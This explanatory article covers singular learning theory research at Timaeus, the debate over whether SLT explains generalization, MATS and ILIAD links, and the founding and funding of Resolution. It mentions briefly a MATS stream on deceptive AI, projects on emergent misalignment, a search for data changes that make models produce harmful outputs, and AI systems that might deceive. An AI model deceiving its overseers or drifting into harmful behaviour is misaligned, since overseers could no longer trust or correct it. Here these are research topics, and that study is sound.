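UK AISI funded *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025). Edmund Lau, an equal first author and former Timaeus collaborator, had developed the LLC estimator in Melbourne and by then worked at AISI. The other four authors were at Timaeus.

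The theory considers a sender who transmits a model first and then the data encoded with its help. For a suitable code, the extra length compared with knowing the true distribution is about λ·log n, the complexity term in Watanabe's formula. A less formal argument extends this to rounding a network's weights:

bits per parameter ≈ (LLC / d) · log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of parameters and ε the acceptable rise in loss. With ε = 1/1024, a classical model, whose LLC is d/2, needs about 5 bits per parameter. A model whose LLC is d/10 needs about 1.

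Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of rounded values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5 and compared it with the estimated LLC. Over a large part of training, the relationship between the two was close to linear, with an R² of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit).

They present this as an independent check on LLC estimates in large models, where nobody knows the true value. The check is useful but weaker than the fit suggests. The LLC and the required precision both rose during training, so any other quantity that rose steadily would also have correlated with them. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of rounded values, but the reported fit uses the number of values. The two can look alike over a narrow range. Urdshals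 and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true LLCs. The paper moves towards a limit on compression but does not establish how small a stolen model could be.

### Does singular learning theory explain generalization?

The main theoretical criticism came a month after Timaeus launched, when Joar Skalse (2023) argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that SLT does not explain why neural networks generalize. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points will usually predict new points badly, yet a network with 500,000 parameters can learn from 50,000 images of digits and classify new ones well. Such a network can often fit random labels too, so redundant parameters cannot be the whole reason it generalizes, and something must steer it towards simple functions.

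Singular learning theory (SLT) offers a candidate explanation for why neural networks generalize, which is that Bayesian learners prefer solutions with a low local learning coefficient (LLC). Skalse objected that a low LLC does not necessarily mean a simple function. Whether it does depends on how a model's parameters map to functions, which SLT's general theorems do not specify.

His example was a polynomial of degree four whose higher coefficients are products of several parameters. Murfet doubted whether it had the LLCs that Skalse claimed, with good reason. If the inputs vary, each of the five coefficients contributes one half, so every polynomial in the family has an LLC of 5/2. But a model with one parameter, u, makes Skalse's point:

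f(x) = (1 + u³) · x²

At u = 0 the model computes x², and the loss nearby grows like u⁶, which gives an LLC of 1/6. At u = −1 it computes zero for every input and the LLC is 1/2, so by this measure x² is simpler than the zero function.

In the discussion below *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet largely agreed. He separated two questions. The first is how a model with too many parameters can generalize at all, which he thought SLT came close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular do so on real data, which he said SLT was far from answering. He did argue that SLT makes the second question more precise. In Watanabe's theory, the expected error is roughly

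L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is the loss of the solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the fit to the data varies across the posterior. One can then ask why all three quantities are small for neural networks. Murfet also accepted that some writing about SLT had misled readers, and located its value in the study of phase transitions and emerging structure.

Liam Carroll, who had written one of the introductions that Skalse criticized, called the polynomial example pathological and expected the LLC to track simplicity in practice. Another commenter suggested a reason. When a network with four hidden neurons learns from data generated by a network with three, the spare neuron leaves some parameters free, which lowers the LLC. Skalse thought the LLC almost certainly correlates with simplicity in neural networks, but pointed out that this requires assumptions beyond SLT's theorems.

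*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) later supplied some of what was missing for one small class of networks. These networks learned addition modulo a prime, using neurons that square their input. Grokking occurs when a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, starts to generalize. The researchers worked at universities and research institutes in Pisa, London, Oxford and Dresden.

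Each hidden neuron has 3p weights, but rescaling its incoming weights and compensating in its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged, so each neuron normally adds (3p − 1)/2 to the LLC, or 16 when p = 11. A solution that needs fewer distinct neurons therefore generally has a lower LLC, in line with the spare-neuron argument. Cullen and colleagues also found that the estimated LLC tracked the onset of generalization during training. They do not claim that the LLC explains the delay, which they attribute to the optimizer. Their work supports Skalse's own guess that SLT might help to explain grokking, but it does not answer his broader criticism.

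FAR.AI's summary of Hoogland's 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, still makes the stronger claim that SLT "explains why neural networks generalize".

SLT's formulas become exact only as the number of examples goes to infinity, and *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that with finite data and many parameters the errors could be enormous. When Skalse made a similar point, Murfet replied that the question was empirical and cited the toy model of superposition, where the formula worked well with few examples. That model is tiny, and Murfet acknowledged that the question was open for large language models.

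### Predicting transitions in advance

When it launched, Timaeus said the strongest criticism of its agenda was that it was unclear how common phase transitions are. A commenter on the announcement asked researchers to specify whether by "phase transition" they meant an S-shaped loss curve or something more precise. By 2024, Timaeus had conceded that larger models do not go through the same sharp transitions as small ones.

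Gleave, who informally advised Timaeus, remained cautious because he had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain little in practice. He said he would need more evidence than usual to be convinced by this one.

Predicting a change during training before it happens would be strong evidence for the LLC. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey that covers the LLC as background to interpretability, notes that researchers have mostly matched LLC changes to known events after training finished. It found no case where anyone had predicted a transition in advance. Wang and Murfet came closest when they changed the training data to speed up or prevent the formation of induction heads, but they already knew from earlier runs which circuit to target.

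## MATS, Iliad and the move into Resolution

Timaeus grew partly out of the mentoring programme MATS. In the winter of 2022–23, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger supervised Jesse Hoogland in a MATS stream on deceptive AI. According to MATS, this was when Hoogland became interested in how AI systems develop during training. He then helped organize the 2023 conferences on singular learning theory (SLT) and developmental interpretability, which led to Timaeus's first research agenda.

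Hoogland's cohort had 58 participants and 17 mentors, some of them from Anthropic. It worked online for six weeks, then spent two months in Berkeley. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded Apollo Research, was also a member. Hoogland has called MATS "the inflection point" that set him up as a safety researcher. MATS publishes the quote as a testimonial, but the dates support it, since planning for Timaeus began in June 2023, within months of the winter programme.

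### Hubinger, Kidd and the first grant

Hubinger stayed involved after Hoogland left MATS. When Timaeus launched, it named Hubinger and David "davidad" Dalrymple as its two advisers. Hubinger was also a lead funder of its first grant, $142,000 through the online funding platform Manifund, along with Ryan Kidd of MATS, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch. Hubinger and Kidd acted as individuals, so the grant did not come from MATS.

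Hubinger had therefore supervised Hoogland, Timaeus's executive director, before he advised and funded the organization. That is a good reason to trust his judgement of Hoogland, but it also makes the grant weak evidence that SLT had persuaded anyone outside Hoogland's circle. Timaeus said at the time that it could use another $500,000 and would try to raise $1–5 million in the second quarter of 2024 if the research went well.

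### The SLT stream at MATS

MATS later offered streams based on Timaeus's research. An early stream, *Developmental Interpretability*, followed the original agenda closely. Its central question was whether SLT could help researchers detect phase transitions during training and eventually prevent dangerous capabilities and harmful values from forming.

After Daniel Murfet left the University of Melbourne in early 2025, he and Hoogland led a broader stream. MATS lists the local learning coefficient (LLC), its refined versions, susceptibilities and the Bayesian influence function (BIF) as the tools of a typical empirical project. One suggested project was to apply the BIF to unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a trained model. Another was to predict how much harmful code in the training data would produce emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind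 of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. A third was to find changes to the data that would make a model produce harmful outputs. Participants with a theoretical background could instead try to prove that the sampling methods behind these tools converge.

Most participants joined two to four other people on a team led by one of the mentors, though some worked alone or brought their own collaborators. The mentors suggested several projects for each participant to choose from. Both mentors met the whole team every week, and each participant also met at least one of them individually every other week. Between meetings they used a Discord server and arranged calls to program or debug together.

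Applicants needed research experience, and the mentors looked for publications by default. Applicants did not need to know SLT, although those who passed the first round had to do some background reading.

How much research the stream produced is hard to establish because MATS does not name the participants in its description. Co-authorship is an unreliable substitute. MATS credits a review of mechanistic interpretability by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues to its fellow Joseph Miller. Hoogland and Murfet are also among the 29 authors, but that does not mean Miller belonged to their stream. Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic are co-authors too, which makes the review a joint publication between people at Anthropic and Timaeus. With so many authors, it is weak evidence of how closely any two of them worked together.

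### The ILIAD conferences

Timaeus's researchers met other theorists at ILIAD, a conference series on mathematical approaches to alignment. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who handled strategy and outreach when Timaeus launched, co-announced the first conference in 2024. All three conferences have taken place at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, and participants could propose and lead their own sessions at each.

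| Conference | Dates | Size | Named roles for Timaeus or Resolution staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILIAD | 28 August–3 September 2024 | About 120 attended | Hoogland led the SLT track; Murfet was a confirmed speaker |
| ILIAD 2: ODYSSEY | 25–29 August 2025 | More than 100 expected | Murfet and Hoogland were confirmed attendees |
| ILIAD III: AENEID | 3–7 August 2026 | 150–200 expected | Geoffrey Irving took part in a public debate |

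For the first conference, ILIAD planned several workshop tracks besides Hoogland's. One covered agent foundations, the mathematical study of how agents reason and what they want. Another, led by Paul Riechers of the research organization Simplex, covered computational mechanics, which studies how complex systems store and process information. Confirmed speakers included Adam Shai, also of Simplex, and the agent foundations researchers Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy.

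Shai and Garrabrant were on the list again in 2025, when ILIAD also named Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory. These lists show that Timaeus belonged to the same small community as Simplex and ARC, but they are not evidence of joint research. Timaeus had a closer tie to ILIAD itself, because Hoogland took an organizing role in 2024 by leading a track.

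The first conference also produced a collection of nine workshop papers. In *Proceedings of ILIAD*, Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025) explained that academic journals were a poor fit for much abstract and long-term alignment research. They acknowledged that the first issue had taken more than eight months and that they had assigned reviews at random, so people often judged work outside their expertise. For the second issue, they aimed to take two months or less and planned to pay about $200 for a useful review.

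The Proceedings were of limited use to Timaeus as a place to publish. In reply to a reader, Jess Riedel said the editors generally avoided topics that good journals already accepted, and gave "almost all interpretability" as the example. A paper on the mathematics of SLT might fit that policy, but most of Timaeus's experiments on language models would not. Riedel has since become one of two managing editors of the Alignment Journal, a separate peer-reviewed venue for foundational work. Irving gave feedback on its launch plan, but neither Murfet nor Edmund Lau has a confirmed role there.

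ILIAD's *Announcing*, which invited applications for the 2026 conference, still listed SLT among the topics. By then, Timaeus's leaders had moved to Resolution, whose most visible contribution concerned a different subject. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute debate there between Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about alignment. Yudkowsky opened by suggesting that aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was beyond current human institutions. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They discussed how Resolution hoped to have an effect, then spent much of their time on scalable oversight, Irving's speciality.

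Iliad, the organization behind the conferences of the same name, now also runs courses. It describes its Intensive as a broad, taught introduction to technical alignment, so SLT can take up only part of it. The Intensive lasts four weeks, or three in the accelerated version that followed the 2026 conference. Iliad also launched a three-month mentored fellowship in applied mathematics for alignment. It selects applicants for all these programmes by their estimated mathematical strength and recruits from much the same pool as the SLT stream at MATS.

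### Why Timaeus's leaders joined a larger organization

Resolution began in June 2026 with seven founders. Irving had been chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and had earlier worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from UK AISI's Alignment Team, which had run the Alignment Project, a £30 million research programme. Murfet, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus. Of the four people who launched Timaeus in 2023, only Gietelink Oldenziel did not co-found Resolution.

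The scientific case for combining the two groups was that each had something the other lacked. The UK AISI group worked on scalable oversight, which is the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides between them. Resolution argued that SLT might identify the "knobs" of training, such as the moments when an intervention would most affect a model's behaviour, but could not determine how to set them, because it has no account of what the behaviour should be. For example, Wang and Murfet could speed up or hinder the formation of induction heads, but their method could not determine whether a model should have them. Scalable oversight could supply that guidance.

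In scalable oversight, a theorist may prove that debate has a safe equilibrium, a state in which neither debater gains by changing strategy, but the proof is of little use if training never reaches it. Resolution hoped learning theory would show which equilibria training can reach.

At launch, this combination was still a plan. Resolution's founders cited their experience of working together, but the joint 2025 paper was about compression, not scalable oversight. They also argued that ideas would move faster within a single organization, since separate groups that exchange ideas every six months would get only a few rounds if superintelligence arrives within a few years.

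Automated research was the other main reason. Resolution pointed to the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025 and to recent mathematical results by AI models, including a disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture. It expected theory to make automation more reliable, because proofs and experiments reveal different mistakes. It admitted that automation might not work in time, since some errors in judgement are very hard to catch even when the AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone.

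Automation on this scale needs money for computing and, in some cases, access to models that AI companies have not released widely. Resolution thought a large organization could raise funds more easily than several small ones and spread the cost of the good security that companies may demand before sharing such models. It also judged that no existing theory nonprofit had changed how deep learning works at the frontier. That judgement applies to Timaeus, although Resolution did not single it out.

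Joining an AI company would have solved some of these problems. The founders chose independence partly because, as they put it, "We might need to yell". If their research found only obstacles to alignment, they could say so more loudly from outside a company. Jack Clark welcomed this independence for the same reason in *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026), although he co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that Resolution might have to criticize.

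### Structure and money

Resolution aimed to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, compared with Timaeus's eight in early 2025. To keep some of the advantages of small teams, it adopted a federated structure, in which a handful of research directors report to Irving but have substantial freedom over the direction, culture and hiring of their own areas. Besides SLT and scalable oversight, the possible areas at launch included game theory, heuristic arguments (ways to reason about what a model knows without a full proof) and the study of model personas. Resolution's choice among these depended on which directors it could hire.

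The founders first wanted to raise $100–150 million, but they soon secured more, as Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reported. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

The same funder had supported Timaeus on a much smaller scale. Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* records two Open Philanthropy grants in January 2025, totaling $1,557,000. The base grant to Resolution is nearly seventy times as large. This supports the founders' view that a large organization could raise money more easily, but for now Resolution depends on Coefficient Giving as its only funder. It hopes to add others once it has results from partly automated research.

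### Early-career researchers

Resolution, the larger organization, gave up part of Timaeus's earlier work. It said at launch that it did not plan to recruit or develop people who still needed substantial mentorship. In November 2023, Timaeus had planned online demo days where junior and independent researchers could present their work, and Murfet and Hoogland later mentored at MATS. In its review of 2024, Timaeus still described outreach as part of its mission, alongside research.

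Resolution worried about the effect of this decision on the field, which already lacked experienced researchers who could help found new organizations. Resolution would be competing for them, and opportunities for younger researchers might shrink as a result. It considered that a real loss, because successful automation would make new ideas more valuable and because healthy sciences depend on contact between generations.

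Resolution's remedies relied mostly on other organizations. It asked for ideas about how the field could create postdoc-like positions, and said it was talking to groups that focus on training. It did not name them, though Iliad's courses are the kind of work it described. It also planned to publish quickly and openly after checking for dangerous uses, to share its automation tools where security allowed, and to advocate to funders for smaller organizations. It said it might also pass on some of its own funding.

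The last of these plans has made the most visible progress. The base grant from Coefficient Giving includes a small regranting budget, which Resolution intends to spend on good alignment research elsewhere and on shared infrastructure for the field. It has not earmarked any of this money for training. Meanwhile, part of the conditional $52 million rewards success in hiring, which adds to the competition for experienced people that originally worried the founders.

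### What remains of Timaeus

Timaeus no longer operates as a separate research group. In January 2026, it was still recruiting under its own name, offering contract work from hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London (*Research Scientist and Research Engineer Roles*). By June, its leaders and other researchers had joined Resolution, which is based mainly in Berkeley and has remote staff in London and Melbourne. The Timaeus name was still in use in August, when the group commented on outside uses of the BIF. Resolution described the change as two groups of people joining forces and did not mention a legal merger, so Timaeus may still exist as a legal entity.

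The link with MATS has changed more. Holness-Tofts now offers a MATS stream on behalf of Resolution, but it is for people who want to found organizations, find talent or help run a research team. MATS lists five years at a top consultancy as one suitable background. Participants may help launch or revamp a grantmaking or fellows programme at Resolution, which could eventually restore some support for newer researchers. MATS's description of the SLT stream still lists Murfet and Hoogland as being at Timaeus, so it isn't evidence that the stream continued after the move.

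SLT remains an active subject at Resolution, and the organization's name partly alludes to it. The organization launched as Sequent and changed its name two weeks later, after its founders discovered a new formal verification company called Sequent. In *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*, Irving wrote that the new name refers both to an algorithm for finding proofs in logic and to resolution of singularities, a mathematical technique on which Sumio Watanabe built SLT.

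The technique changes coordinates so that a complicated loss landscape becomes, near each point, a product of simple powers. The round bowl w₁² + w₂² shows how this works. Setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv turns the loss into u²(1 + v²). The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so only u² affects how the loss approaches its minimum. The new coordinates also shrink areas near u = 0, by a factor of |u|. For each coordinate in which the loss behaves like u²ᵏ and the area factor like |u|ʰ, one calculates

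(h + 1) / 2k

and the smallest result is the learning coefficient, λ. Here k and h are both 1, so λ is 1, the value that classical statistics gives for two parameters. For landscapes with real singularities, the right coordinates are much harder to find, and the theorem guarantees that they exist.

In October 2026, Resolution announced that AI agents had written a version of this theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that one researcher worked with agents on a 112-page plan, and an orchestrating agent then assigned the steps to other agents. They produced about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000, almost as much as Timaeus's first grant. Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of SLT. The theorem was known long before, so the project is better evidence that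 Resolution can automate mathematics than that SLT can make AI systems safer.
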